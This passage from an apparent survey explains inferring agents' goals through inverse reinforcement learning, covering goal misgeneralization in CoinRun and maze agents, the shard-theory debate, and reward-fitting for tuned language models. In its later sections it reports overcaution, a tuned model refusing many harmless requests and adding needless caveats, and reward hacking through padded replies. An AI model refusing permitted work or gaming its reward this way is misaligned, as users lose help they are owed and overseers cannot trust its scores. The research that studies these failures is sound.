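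Applying the method to trained networks would require tasks in which the observer knows the network's goal. Using the training reward, the obvious candidate, assumes that the network learned to pursue it, which is often what the observer is trying to find out.

### Agents that are still learning

An agent that is still learning departs from the standard behavioural models more systematically, because its reward stays the same while its policy improves as it learns which actions earn more reward. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from such an agent. The agent sees the reward for each action it takes, but the observer sees only the actions. What the observer can infer depends on whether the agent eventually stops making mistakes.

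Take the simplest setting, in which the learner repeatedly chooses from the same options. Its *regret* after T choices is what it has lost by not taking the best action every time:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_a N_a \left(R_{\text{best}} - R(a)\right),$$

where N_a is the number of times it has taken action a, and R_best is the reward of the best action. A *no-regret* learner is one whose average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. Suppose there are two actions with rewards between 0 and 1, and the learner tries B ten times in its first hundred choices and takes A ever after. An observer can find the better action by guessing that it is whichever one the learner took last. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the total loss from acting on this guess exceeds the learner's own regret by at most 1. In tasks with many states, the same strategy costs at most 1 extra per state.

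The observer can't tell how much better A is. If A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, the learner's total regret is 10. If B is worth 0.9, the total regret is 1. In both cases the average regret goes to zero as the learner keeps choosing, so both reward functions fit a no-regret learner. A particular learning rule might try B more often when the two rewards are close, and an observer who knew the rule could use that, but many rules satisfy the no-regret condition.

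Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can do better by considering a learner that always takes A. This learner has no regret whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or both 0.5. An observer who guesses the midpoint, 0.75 and 0.25, is off by about 0.35 in either case, measured as the straight-line distance between the pairs of numbers, and more data never reduces this error.

A Boltzmann learner reveals more because it never stops making mistakes. At each step it chooses by Boltzmann rationality, using its current estimate of the rewards. Its estimates approach the true rewards, but β stays fixed. If A is worth 2 more than B and β is 1, the learner ends up choosing A 88% of the time and B 12%. It keeps losing about 0.24 per choice on average, so it is not a no-regret learner. An observer can infer from these continuing mistakes how much more A is worth than B.

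The method is to count all the past choices and treat them as if they came from one fixed Boltzmann policy. With two actions, the inferred gap is

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{N_A}{N_B},$$

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of times the learner has chosen each action. Suppose the learner picks at random for its first 100 choices and has the right estimates after that. On average, it will have chosen A 138 times after 200 choices, which gives an inferred gap of 0.8. The estimate rises to about 1.7 after 1,000 choices and 1.96 after 10,000, because the early choices make up a smaller and smaller share of the total.

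Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the learner's total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster than that, so the observer's average error goes to zero. It shrinks more slowly when the learner rarely takes some action, and in larger environments the observer learns only about the states the learner visits. The observer also has to know β, as in the hundred-choice example.

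Learned agents could resemble either kind of learner. If training makes a network almost always pick the highest-reward action, its choices will reveal which action that is and little else. If the network keeps some randomness, the frequencies of its choices may reveal more. But in this setting R is the reward the learner receives, so an observer of a network in training would be recovering the training reward. The theorems don't cover what the network pursues once training ends and the situations change.

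### When the reward itself changes

Counting past choices works because the learner's behaviour stabilises. If the agent's reward changes instead, the average may match neither the old preference nor the new one, like the pooled estimate in the hundred-choice example. Counting only recent choices would reveal the current preference but use less data.

As with the medical AI, a change in behaviour may come from new beliefs or from a new goal. An experimenter can separate the two by controlling the feedback. A learner with a fixed reward should stop changing its behaviour once it has nothing left to learn, and should change it again if the payoffs switch. An agent that drifts towards new goals, as some language model agents may do in long tasks, could keep changing without any new information.

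Language models add a complication because they can adapt within a conversation even though their weights usually stay fixed. Each reply depends on everything in the conversation so far. If a user reports after each round how many points option A or B earned, the model may shift towards the better option much as a learner would. Its policy, the rule that maps conversations to replies, stays the same and seems to change only if the observer leaves the conversation out of the state.

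This makes some experiments easier than they would be with a person. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' observer sees one choice from each stage of learning and has to average over the stages. An experimenter with a frozen model can copy the conversation after the tenth round, run it a thousand times, and measure how often the model picks A at that point. The experimenter can then edit the reported scores so that B earned more. A model that chose A for its points should move towards B, while one that chose A for another reason, such as its position in the list, should stay with A.

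## What trained game-playing agents pursue in new levels

Editing the scores in a conversation creates a case where two possible goals lead to different choices. Video games allow the same kind of test on a larger scale, because an experimenter can train a network on a known reward and then redesign the levels. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first demonstrations of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in new levels but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded. An agent that just gets stuck has lost its skills, which is a different failure.

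### Coins, cheese and keys

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play it from screen images, using 100,000 computer-generated levels. The only reward was a reward of 10 for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran to the end of the level and usually ignored the coin.

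The agent often picked up the coin anyway, because the coin lay in its path. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent got the coin in 59.1% of them, only slightly more often than a simple program that just moved or jumped to the right, which got it in 55.5%. Armstrong and colleagues think the small difference could come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

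Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in three maze tasks.

| Task | Training levels | New levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | cheese always in the top-right corner | cheese anywhere | went to the corner |
| Coloured objects | reward for reaching a yellow line | a red line and a yellow gem | usually went to the gem |
| Keys and chests | reward for opening chests; twice as many chests as keys | twice as many keys as chests | collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

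The agent in the second task chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding runs where the red line blocked the way. In the third task, opening a chest uses up a key, so half the keys in the new levels were useless. The agent sometimes spent the rest of a level trying to reach the corner of the screen where the game displays the keys it already held.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the CoinRun agent much more likely to go for the coin. In the cheese maze, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

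### Another goal is still one goal

Saying that the CoinRun agent pursues the end of the level still describes it as having a fixed utility function, but one that rewards moving right instead of getting the coin. Both reward functions fit the training levels equally well, so the agent may have been heading for the end of the level all along, and its goal need not have changed when the coin moved. The experiments therefore refute only the narrower assumption that a trained agent's utility function is the reward it trained on. Langosco and colleagues compare the problem to the ambiguity in IRL that Amin and Singh removed by changing the environment.

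If an agent pursued no single goal, a goal fitted to its behaviour in half of the new levels would poorly predict its behaviour in the other half. The agent might go back for the coin in some levels and run past it in others, with no simple feature distinguishing them. It might set off towards the cheese and turn back halfway, although nothing had changed except its own position. Given pairs of objects, it might prefer crosses to rings, rings to diamonds, and diamonds to crosses.

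A test in CoinRun supported the one-goal description of the agent. "Move right" and "go to the end wall" predict the same behaviour in ordinary levels, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall in 114 runs, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

The network has a second output, the *critic*, which estimates future reward. The critic guides training but doesn't choose actions. Its estimates were highest next to the end wall, and a visible coin made no detectable difference to them. Someone who treated these estimates as the agent's goal would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

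Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't test whether one goal covers all of an agent's runs. It compares two explanations of a run τ: an agent with a goal, or a "device" that reacts to what is in front of it by a fixed rule. The probability of the run under the first explanation is

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R),$$

where η(R) is the prior probability of each reward function. Every term uses one reward function for the whole run, but the next run gets a new sum. An agent that sought the cheese in one maze and the corner in the next would therefore count as goal-directed in both. Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on paths that they had scripted in a 20-by-20 grid. A path that led to the goal's old position got a probability of 0.9999 of coming from an agent. A path that wandered at random until it met a memorised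 route got 0.07.

### Cheese or corner

A closer study of one maze agent found behaviour that a single simple goal explains less well. This agent had trained with the cheese somewhere in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. In new mazes it went for the cheese only some of the time, and in one sample it got the cheese 69% of the time. AI safety researcher Alex Turner and several colleagues had studied the network and suspected that distances explained its choices. In 2023 Peli, working with Turner, tested this statistically.

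In many mazes, the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so the agent's route doesn't show which one it prioritizes. Peli generated 10,000 runs, each in a different maze, and kept the 5,239 that contained a *decision square*, where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Always guessing the more common outcome was right 71.4% of the time. Peli then fitted logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of distances into a probability that the agent gets the cheese. Peli fitted each regression on 80% of the data, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over many random splits.

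| Distance used alone | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cheese to corner, straight line | 77.3% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 76.1% |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | 75.4% |
| Cheese to corner, in steps | 73.2% |
| Decision square to corner, straight line | 71.2% |
| Decision square to corner, in steps | 70.9% |

Peli tried eleven variables, and most of the others measured distance to the 5-by-5 area rather than to the corner square. Six of the eleven predicted better than guessing whether the agent would get the cheese. In every case, the agent was more likely to get it when the distance was shorter.

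Together, the top three distances in the table correctly predicted 82.4% of outcomes. This is more than a third fewer errors than always guessing the more common outcome would produce.

### Why straight lines matter

Suppose the agent simply discounts the future and gives the cheese a fixed value c and the corner a fixed value k. If the cheese is d steps away and the corner D steps away, it goes for the cheese when

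$$\gamma^d c > \gamma^D k, \qquad \text{or} \qquad D - d > \frac{\ln(k/c)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}.$$

With a discount factor γ of 0.95 and the corner worth 20% more than the cheese, the two goals are equally attractive when the cheese is about 3.6 steps closer to the agent than the corner is. The agent therefore goes for the cheese whenever the cheese is at least four steps closer.

Straight-line distance doesn't appear in this condition. Two mazes can both have the cheese 12 steps away and the corner 20 steps away, even if the cheese is two squares from the mouse behind a wall in one and at the end of a long corridor in the other. A discounting agent with fixed values would treat the two mazes alike, and even a noisy one would choose the cheese about equally often in both. If the real agent goes for the cheese more often when it is behind the wall, no choice of c, k and γ can explain the difference.

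Under the same condition, the number of steps to the corner matters as much as the number of steps to the cheese, because only the difference between the two matters. But when Peli used the steps to the corner alone, the predictions were no better than guessing. This is weaker evidence, because both distances tend to be longer in larger mazes, so their effects could mask each other.

The mouse's straight-line distance from the cheese is harder to fit into a fixed utility function than the cheese's straight-line distance from the corner. The cheese stays where it is during a run, so an analyst can account for its distance from the corner by assigning more utility to cheese near the corner. This adds one feature to the utility function, like noise in the tea and coffee example. The mouse's distance from the cheese, however, changes as the mouse moves. A path around a wall may take the mouse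 further from the cheese in a straight line even as the remaining walk gets shorter, so the mouse's tendency to go for the cheese could weaken on the way. To keep a single utility function, the analyst would have to reward closeness itself.

The evidence is weakest for the effect of the straight-line distance between the mouse and the cheese. This distance has a correlation of 0.886 with the number of steps between them, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Dropping either one from the three-distance model lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping the straight-line distance didn't lower accuracy. Peli is confident about the effects of the steps to the cheese and the cheese's straight-line distance from the corner, but has only weak confidence in the effect of the mouse's straight-line distance from the cheese.

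Correlated variables also complicated a regression on all six useful distances. It reached 84.1%, but the coefficients of two distances changed sign. For example, a shorter walk from the cheese to the corner went with getting the cheese more often when considered alone, but less often in the combined model. A third distance, the walk from the cheese to the 5-by-5 area, kept its sign but lost almost all its influence. Peli kept only the remaining three and describes this procedure as not fully rigorous.

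Some of the support came from mazes edited by hand. When the walk to the cheese was lengthened but every straight-line distance stayed the same, the agent was less likely to step towards the cheese at the decision square. This check was useful because a noisy agent has more chances to go astray on a longer walk, so it could miss the cheese more often even if its preferences ignored distance.

### Several goals, or one complicated goal

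Turner and Peli favour an explanation from shard theory. The theory holds that training leaves an agent with several learned influences on its decisions, called shards, each most active in situations like those in which training rewarded it. In the training mazes, the agent earned its reward by reaching cheese that was close to both the mouse and the corner. A cheese shard should therefore be strongest when both distances are short, as the regressions suggest. Peli compares the network to a coalition of simple components, each with more votes in some situations than in others.

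Peli gives two reasons for preferring this description. The agent's priorities may change as it moves through a maze, in which case no fixed values for cheese and corner would describe it. If they don't change, some utility function may fit, but it would need such an odd mixture of distances that a list of shards would be shorter. An observer can't tell which of these is right from choices at the decision square, because each maze contributes only one. They would have to compare the agent's choices at several places in the same maze.

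Peli also proposes a rival explanation that uses one fairly simple utility function:

- On each turn, the agent gets more value the closer it is to the top-right corner.
- Reaching the cheese adds a fixed amount.
- The agent discounts the future.
- It doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the game.

Such an agent would go for cheese near the corner because it would expect to collect the bonus and then keep enjoying its position. Reaching cheese in a distant part of the maze would take many turns away from the corner, and discounting would shrink the bonus. This explains both effects Peli is confident about. Like one explanation of the medical AI's switch to treatment A, it relies on the agent having a false belief. Peli did not test this explanation and doubts that it would predict the agent's choices well, but thinks it deserves "a fair shot".

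In the discussion under Peli's post, one critic objected that the network was too weak to support conclusions about smarter agents. The critic predicted that by the time agents reach human-level ability, describing them as cheese-finders will be simpler and more accurate than describing them with shard theory. On this view, the distance effects appear only because the agent often misses the cheese. The critic offered to bet at even odds that DreamerV3, a stronger learning algorithm that builds a model of its environment, would get the cheese in more than 90% of new mazes after the same training.

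Turner replied that the network was strong enough for its task, since it got the cheese in nearly every training episode. A network with a quarter as many channels in each layer also got the cheese nearly every time in training, and a colleague's retrained networks behaved much like the original. Even an agent that trained with the cheese anywhere in a 15-by-15 area sometimes went to the corner instead. Turner said it would be somewhat surprising if DreamerV3 succeeded more than 90% of the time. Turner thinks that shards describe GPT-4 and people better than a single fixed objective does, but the maze results are not evidence for that claim.

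Turner and the critic disagreed less about the effect of training. The critic suggested scattering the possible cheese positions across the maze during training instead of grouping them in a corner. Turner agreed this had a good chance of producing an agent that sought cheese almost everywhere. If so, the mixture of goals may come from narrow training, and more varied training could remove it without changing the network's size or design.

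Another objection is that "shard" has no agreed formal definition, which makes it hard to say what behaviour would count against the theory. *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory*, written by someone with a background in reinforcement learning, calls the theory "slightly esoteric and confusing" and restates it in standard machine-learning terms. Turner does distinguish agents that plan using predicted consequences, as a shard agent can, from agents that search for the best way to achieve one objective across all situations.

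A model with a cheese shard and a corner shard whose strengths depend on distance can make the same predictions as a model with one fixed utility function that includes those distances. Only testing predictions in new mazes, using features chosen in advance, could favour one model over the other. Peli's regressions used distances that the researchers had picked after watching videos of the agent, and neither full model has been tested this way.

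### What later agents have shown

All of these agents were small networks trained between 2021 and 2023 on narrow sets of levels. Later experiments repeated the main finding with new agents and measured it more precisely.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built new versions of the maze tasks and varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and its substitute require different actions. They explain why a small share may not be enough to teach the agent the intended goal. If the cheese is worth 1 and only 1% of training levels put it away from the corner, an agent that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 per level on average, so training has little to correct.

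In the corner maze and in keys and chests, agents given ordinary training on random levels pursued the substitute goal until about 10% of the levels separated the two goals. In a maze where the cheese usually sat on a dish, about 1% was enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also put the cheese in 122 different places in one maze, keeping the walls and starting point the same. Some agents reached the cheese in part of the maze but missed it elsewhere, occasionally at isolated spots, so neither "get the cheese" nor "go to the corner" fully describes what they do.

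They also tried training the agent on the levels where its regret, the shortfall from the best possible score, was highest. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so this method shows it more of those levels. The best version worked even when only one level in 100,000 originally separated the goals, but it needed the exact best possible score. When the program had to estimate that score in the keys-and-chests task, the method did worse than ordinary training.

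The most direct test of a fixed utility function comes from Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained about 300 maze agents, each to reach an object of one colour and shape, then trained many of them on a second object. They then tested each agent 100 times on every pair of 24 objects (276 pairs), placing both objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first. Nothing in training required the agents to have consistent preferences among these objects.

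Brown and Young gave each object one score per agent and applied Boltzmann rationality. Suppose an agent chooses crosses over rings 88% of the time and rings over diamonds 73% of the time. The score gaps are then about 2 and 1, which add up to 3, so the model predicts that the agent chooses crosses over diamonds 95% of the time. If the agent preferred diamonds to crosses instead, no set of scores could fit its choices. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. Excluding near-ties, where the two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, the model correctly predicted the agent's preferred object in 89.7% of the held-out pairs.

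A much simpler utility function predicted the agents' choices nearly as well. In a separate comparison fitted to all the data, Brown and Young gave each colour and each shape a score and added the two scores for each object. This function needs 10 numbers per agent instead of 24, and it kept 88% of the improvement over random guessing. These agents' choices therefore fit a restricted utility function, even though a function this restricted could easily have failed to fit them.

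Further training changed the scores but did not erase the effects of earlier training. An agent that trained on blue diamonds and then on crosses still favoured blue objects and diamonds. Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 79% of clear-cut pairs, compared with 72% for a version that used only the last stage of training. A utility function fitted after the first stage would therefore be out of date after the second, but still of some use.

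Which feature an agent pursues seems to depend on the details of the experiment. Shape usually mattered more than colour to Brown and Young's agents, while Langosco and colleagues' agent chose colour over shape, preferring the yellow gem to the red line. The two experiments used different objects and networks.

Brown and Young used one network design, with 4.8 million parameters, and trained each agent only once. Their agents are too small to test the prediction that a single goal will describe stronger agents better. Their result is compatible with the distance effects in Peli's study, because each preference is an average over 100 random mazes, which largely cancels out the effects of layout. An agent could choose crosses over rings in most mazes and still go for the ring whenever it was just behind a wall.

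## Inverse reinforcement learning applied to language models

Brown and Young could put two objects in a maze and record which one an agent reached first. A language model produces text, so anyone who applies IRL to it must first decide what counts as a choice.

### Treating text as behaviour

One approach, from Sun and van der Schaar, treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The state and action fully determine the next state, and a trajectory is a complete reply. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses the same setup.

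The other approach treats the prompt as the state and the whole reply as a single action. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach because it doesn't require assumptions about long-term dynamics. This approach needs no discount factor, and the model can't be wrong about where its action leads, although it may still have false beliefs about the user or the world.

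A tuned language model's probabilities alone are a poor guide to the reward used to tune it. The model first learns to predict a huge collection of text, which makes common phrases likely and rare ones unlikely, and most of these tendencies remain after tuning. IRL studies therefore compare the tuned model's probabilities with those of the model before reinforcement learning, which developers have often already trained on sample replies.

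Developers also use the untuned model as a reference during tuning, usually by subtracting a penalty from the reward when the tuned model moves away from it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that this penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the learned reward is accurate, and stops it from giving the same few high-scoring replies to every prompt.

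### The log-ratio identity

For a prompt x, tuning with this penalty looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right),$$

where y is a reply, r is the reward and π_ref is the untuned model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the tuned model's replies. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. β sets the strength of the penalty, so it plays the part of α in the maximum causal entropy model. A high β here makes the policy *less* sensitive to reward, the reverse of β in Boltzmann rationality.

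To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\right).$$

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π\*. So π\* is the best policy, and taking logarithms of its definition gives the reward:

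$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every reply to a given prompt. Apart from that constant, the reward is β times the log of the probability ratio.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies. Tuning raises the probability of the first from 20% to 40% and lowers that of the second from 80% to 60%. The log-ratio term is β ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.69β for the first reply and β ln(0.6/0.8) = −0.29β for the second, so the first reply's reward is higher by 0.98β. The tuned model still gives the second reply more often, so an observer who looked only at the tuned model would conclude that the second reply had the higher reward.

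Because of the constant, an observer can't compare rewards between prompts. If every reply to one prompt earns 10 and every reply to another earns −10, tuning changes neither set of probabilities, so all the log ratios are zero. The token-by-token version has a similar problem within a reply, because each token's log ratio combines its reward with a potential-shaping term. A high ratio for one token therefore doesn't show that this token earned the reward.

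### A reward for every tuned model

The derivation assumes that tuning maximised a reward, but the formula gives a reward even if it didn't. If someone added random noise to a model's weights, the log ratios between the noisy model and the original would still define a reward, and the noisy model would be exactly optimal for it. This reward is the log-policy reward with the reference model's log-probabilities subtracted.

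In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues likewise conclude that a language model is always optimal for some token-level reward, though they note that this reward may not be "smooth or well-behaved". *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that training a model only to copy sample replies is equivalent to a form of IRL, and recovers a reward for each token from the trained model's log-probabilities. The existence of such a reward is therefore not evidence that a model has a goal.

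### Fitting a separate reward function

Several studies fit a separate reward function to the difference between a tuned and an untuned model. The researchers tune the model on a known reward so they can compare the recovered reward with it.

The early attempt by Joselowitz and colleagues, first posted in 2024, used two small Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward for tuning them. The fitted reward is a weighted sum of features from the network's internal representation of a reply. Each pair used to fit it matches a non-toxic reply from the tuned model with a toxic one from the untuned model, and a maximum-margin method pushes the first reply's score as far above the second's as it can. The method penalises a wrong ordering twice as heavily as it credits a right one.

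Bou and colleagues also use a weighted sum of features, but they return a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single answer. They assume that

$$P(\text{tuned reply preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\alpha\,(R_{\text{tuned}} - R_{\text{untuned}})\right)},$$

which is Boltzmann rationality for two options, with α as the reliability parameter. The data arrive in five rounds, and the distribution from one round becomes the starting point for the next. The models range from 70 million to 8 billion parameters.

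In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a network to pick out the tuned model's reply from a set that also contains four replies by the untuned model. This training makes the network estimate the log ratio. In the two-reply example, suppose an observer sees one reply from each model. The probability that the tuned model gives the first reply and the untuned model the second is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The probability of the reverse is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. When the two replies differ, the first therefore comes from the tuned model 73% of the time. The odds are 2.67 to 1, and their log is 0.98. The method needs only samples of text, so it would work on models whose probabilities are hidden.

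### Agreement with the training reward

Joselowitz and colleagues tested their fitted rewards on 500 held-out comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. Accuracy was 84% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. These scores are weaker evidence about the models' goals than they seem, because the researchers had already sorted the training pairs by toxicity. A method that learns to separate such pairs will learn to detect toxicity almost regardless of the tuned model's goals. The results do depend somewhat on the model, since accuracy fell to 50% for a 70-million-parameter model whose tuning had gone badly.

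Joselowitz and colleagues also saved a reward function after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of these functions classified comments similarly well but gave very different scores. Some mostly penalized toxic text and others mostly rewarded harmless text. A single classifier had supplied the training reward, so this variety shows how little the data constrained the fit. Joselowitz and colleagues instead treat it as a strength that reflects the range of human preferences.

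The reward that Bou and colleagues fitted scored the tuned model's reply higher in 75% of pairs for a 1-billion-parameter model and 77% for an 8-billion-parameter model. With a reward for helpfulness instead of low toxicity, it did so in 73% of pairs for both. Fitting in five rounds instead of one made the distribution over weights much narrower, but accuracy on pairs stayed about the same (75.2% against 76.0%).

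A narrow distribution indicates an accurate estimate only if the model behind it is right. In the hundred-choice example, where the preference weakened halfway through, more data of the same kind would have made an analyst more certain of a wrong answer. Bou and colleagues also report that uncertainty about a text's reward rises with the text's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. This is largely built into the method, because when a reward is a weighted sum with uncertain weights, unusually large feature values make the total more uncertain.

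Some of the same researchers later found that a fitted reward can classify replies better while being further from the true reward (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025, *Learning from Failures*). Their method gives extra weight to pairs that the fitted reward gets wrong or scores almost equally. They measured the distance between the fitted and true rewards after removing differences in scale and shift, so 0 would be a perfect match. On a Pythia model, the version that classified replies best had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.80 and a distance of 0.82, against 0.76 and 0.71 for the standard method. Another version reduced the distance to 0.63 but classified no better than the standard method. An auditor who didn't know the true reward would probably choose the first version.

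Beigi and colleagues report the closest agreement between fitted and true rewards. They tuned Llama-2-7B separately on each of five existing reward models. The rank correlation was between 0.81 and 0.89, and both rewards ranked the same reply higher in 84% to 88% of pairs.

Such agreement is evidence that tuning changed the model's replies roughly as the reward specified, at least on prompts like those in the study. But the model may have learned something that only coincided with the rewarded behavior in training, like the agent that learned to run to the end of the level. If harmless replies in training also tended to be short, a model that learned to be brief would produce much the same data as one that learned to be harmless.

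### Finding rewards that the developers did not intend

Beigi and colleagues mainly aim to find *reward hacking*, where a model scores highly without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. They pass the fitted reward network's internal activity through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses it as a combination of a few active features. Each reply's score then becomes a sum of contributions from those features. They flag any feature whose contribution on known examples of hacking is more than two standard deviations above its usual level.

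For a model that wrote needlessly long replies, the method flagged 22 features, including restatement, padding and unnecessary caveats. For an overcautious model, it flagged 19, many of them stock phrases for refusing or hedging. When the researchers retrained the overcautious model with a penalty on the flagged features, its refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, and it still refused harmful ones about as often as before. This is good evidence that the features affect behaviour when a reward includes them. But the method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so it is of little help in finding a goal that nobody suspects.

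### Retraining on the fitted reward

Another check is to tune a copy of the untuned model on the fitted reward and compare it with one tuned on the true reward.

| Study and model | Measure | Untuned | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues, 70 million parameters | probability of toxic output | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Joselowitz and colleagues, 410 million parameters | probability of toxic output | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |
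| Beigi and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | wins against the original tuned model, judged by GPT-4 | 18.2% | 50% by definition | 48.1% |

The second row is a weak test because even the true reward barely changed the larger Pythia model. Patel and colleagues reduced toxicity to about 6% with their method and 9% with standard IRL, compared with 4% with the true reward.

Retraining a model with an inferred reward can reveal faults that measuring the reward's accuracy misses. When Bou and colleagues retrained a model with the reward from the first of their five rounds, the model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Retraining with rewards from later rounds produced fluent replies and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did.

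Successful retraining shows that a reward is useful, but Abbeel and Ng's theorem implies that a useful reward can be the wrong one. In Beigi and colleagues' comparison, direct preference optimization (DPO) did slightly better than their method, winning 49.6% of the time. DPO never fits a separate reward function. It uses the log ratio in place of a learned reward and trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse replies, in this case the tuned and untuned models' replies.

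### Weighing honesty against kindness

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, use a utility function that psychologists had developed to explain polite speech in people. A speaker has tasted a friend's cake, privately rates it from one to five stars, and chooses among eight descriptions, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The utility of a description u when the true rating is s is

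$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}}(u,s) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}}(u) + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}(u).$$

The utility function has three parts, which reward telling the listener the truth, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a balance between the two. A separate parameter φ describes the balance the speaker wants to appear to strike, from 0 for purely kind to 1 for purely informative. Boltzmann rationality turns utilities into choices. The function has so few parameters that it could easily have failed to fit.

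Murthy and colleagues fitted it to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that were current in early 2025. The average squared error on held-out data was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen parameters, which are an easy standard to beat. The held-out data came from the same conditions as the fitted data, so the result doesn't show that one set of weights works across conditions.

The weight φ rose sharply when the prompt told a model to be informative and fell sharply when it told the model to make the listener feel good. People given similar instructions moved only from 0.49 to 0.37. The fixed-utility assumption could still hold for the models, because a single utility function could reward following instructions, and the instructions are part of the state. Similarly, an employee who is blunt in one meeting and tactful in another may be trying to do what the manager asked in both.

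A change that nobody asked for would be stronger evidence against a fixed utility. Models that reasoned before answering had a φ about 0.2 higher than models that didn't, but for Google and OpenAI the two groups were different models, which may have different utilities. Raising the reasoning budget from low to medium was a cleaner comparison, and it made no clear difference. Murthy and colleagues also varied whether the model was judging someone else's choice, speaking for itself or acting as an assistant. Comparing the three would have been a good test of consistency, but they mostly report averages over them.

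They also tracked two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, during tuning on two sets of feedback with two algorithms. The weights changed most in the first quarter of tuning, and their final values depended more on the starting model than on the feedback or the algorithm. Brown and Young's maze agents also kept traces of their earlier training.

### Is it the same reward in every context?

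None of these studies tests whether a model's reward is the same for every prompt. Joselowitz et al., Bou et al. and Patel et al. assume that it is, because they score each reply without using the prompt. Beigi et al.'s network does read the prompt, so it could learn a different reward for each kind of request without anyone noticing.

Patel and colleagues come closer by fitting a reward to one type of toxicity, such as insults, and testing it on others. The reward often transfers, though threats are the most distinct type. This shows that the fitted reward detects related kinds of text, but not that the tuned model treats them alike.

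A fitted reward can be more consistent than the model it describes. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to prefer replies that agreed with a statement over replies that disagreed. They used either the log ratio as the reward or a separate score computed from the network's internal representation. Both rewards ranked the original replies perfectly. When the researchers reworded the replies without changing their meaning, the separate score was still right every time, but the log ratio was right only about 2% of the time and nearly always ranked disagreement first.

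Razin and colleagues trace this to the log ratio's dependence on exact tokens. Training that raises one reply's score can lower the score of another reply with the same meaning. If we treat the log ratio as the model's utility, these models assign higher utility to agreement in one wording and to disagreement in another, which no utility function over meanings can fit. The experiment used only eight replies, so it is an extreme case. In a broader test with models of up to 8 billion parameters, the log ratio again did worse than the separate score on reworded replies, but it did as well or better when the subject changed from general chat to mathematics or code. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) had earlier found, in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, that the log ratio was on average 3% less accurate under distribution shift, and 7% at worst.

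A proper test would therefore have to use the tuned model's own choices in new contexts. Suppose the two replies from the earlier example also make sense after a second prompt, where the untuned model gives each of them half the time. If the reward gap is still 0.98β, the log-ratio identity implies that the tuned model will give the first reply 73% of the time. Comparing two replies to the same prompt removes the unknown constant, and β cancels out as long as it is the same for both prompts.

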